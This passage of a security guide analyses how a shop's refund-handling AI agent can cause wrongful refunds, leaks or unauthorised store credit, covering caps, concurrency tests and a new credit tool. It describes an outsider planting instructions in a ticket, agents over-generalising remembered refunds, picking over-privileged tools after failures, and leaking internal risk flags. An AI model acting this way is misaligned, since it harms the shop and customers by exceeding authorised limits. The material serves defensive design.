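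A daily budget for all the agent's refunds would limit the damage even if nobody was checking them. With a budget of $2,000, wrongful refunds of $50 would stop within two hours, or sooner if correct refunds had used up part of the budget. Any further refunds that day would need an employee's approval, so the shop has to set the budget high enough for a busy day.

A log check cannot undo a disclosure, so to protect against disclosures the shop has more reason to rely on the fixed recipient and the web restriction than on faster review.

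### What remains after the changes

Wrongful refunds of up to $50 remain possible because the agent needs the same access to issue correct ones. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks from agents' memories, describes an agent that turns the small refunds it remembers into a general rule, even where this encourages abuse. In another scenario, an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and also gives them for parcels that customers had signed for. Both can happen without an attacker, and the conditions for a $30 refund would hold in each case.

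Ordinary network errors can have a similar result. *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, from Wix, explains that the Wix server rejects a second full refund of the same charge but processes a repeated partial refund. If the agent refunds $25, receives no confirmation and tries again, the customer gets $50, and the cap allows it. The refund service could prevent this by giving each decision an identifier and refusing a second payment with the same identifier.

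The refund service can also have faults of its own. The shop can test for several of them on a copy of the system.

| Test | Correct result | Fault that a wrong result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Refund exactly $50 | Accept | The rule says "less than $50" |
| Refund $30 twice on one order | Refuse the second | The cap applies to each request separately |
| Send both $30 requests at once | Refuse one | The total counts only completed refunds |
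| Refund $30 in each of two sessions | Refuse the second | The total restarts with each session |
| Send a refund with no amount | Refuse | The service passes it on as a full refund |

Policy code can easily differ from the rule it is meant to enforce. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that allows refunds of "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below 500. This mismatch is harmless because it only blocks a permitted refund of exactly $500, but the opposite mistake would allow a prohibited refund.

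Simultaneous requests are more dangerous. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive before any has finished. A $5,000 cap that counts only completed transfers allows all three, but one that counts requests blocks the third. At the shop, two simultaneous $30 requests could together exceed $50 in the same way.

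The shop should store the refund total with the order, so that a second ticket about the same pans doesn't allow another $50 in refunds. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that the running totals it describes cover only one session, and that a caller who controls the session identifier can reset a limit by starting a new session. The shop also has to reject refund requests without an amount, because Stripe issues a full refund unless the request specifies a smaller sum.

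Finally, the map covers only the routes someone listed. A reply sent to the right customer may still contain information that customer shouldn't see. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 12 routine tasks without an attacker. In one task, an agent had to process a refund without revealing an internal risk flag on the customer's account. Across all the tasks, agents met every correctness and safety criterion in only 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the test environment. If the customer's record contains such a flag, fixing the recipient or narrowing the token would not keep it out of a reply. The shop would have to remove the flag from what the record tool returns.

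An online image in a reply can also send data outside the shop, even if the recipient is fixed and the agent has no web tool. The shop can prevent this by sending replies as plain text without links.

The narrower token closes one route that the original list missed. With the old token, the agent could read another customer's record and quote it in a reply to this customer. The fixed recipient would not prevent that, but the narrower token stops the agent from opening the record. Credentials therefore deserve early attention even when another change closes as many of the listed routes, because narrowing access can also block routes that nobody has thought of.

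### One new tool

Some months later, the shop connects a tool that issues store credit, so the agent can offer it as an apology for late deliveries. The tool takes an email address, an amount and a short message, and runs on the shop's gift-card system. All the earlier changes are still in place, but the new tool opens three routes to unauthorised action.

| Effect | Conditions that now hold | Change that closes the route |
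|---|---|---|
| Compensation above $50 | The gift-card system accepts any amount and does not count refunds | One $50 total for refunds and credit |
| Credit for a stranger | The agent chooses the email address | Credit only to this customer's account |
| Sending this customer's data outside | The agent chooses the address and writes the message | The same restriction, or a fixed message sent only to this customer |

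The second effect was not on the map before. Stripe returns refunds only to the original payment method, so an outsider who planted an instruction in a ticket could cause a wrongful refund but usually could not collect it. Store credit, however, can go to any address. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in conversations with agents, includes a similar case in which someone tries to get credit instead of an ordinary refund and have it sent to a new email address.

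A fault in the refund service could also lead the agent to use the new tool. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure. If a $50 refund appears to fail, the agent might issue $50 of credit instead. If the refund had gone through, the customer would receive $100 for a $30 lid, and each system would record a payment within its own limit.

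Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent be approved again whenever it gains a tool. For this shop, a reviewer would need to add the store-credit tool to the table of authorised and executable operations, then check which of the closed routes it reopens. A reviewer who looked only at the tool could easily miss the double payment, since $50 of credit is a reasonable apology to a customer who has not already had a refund.
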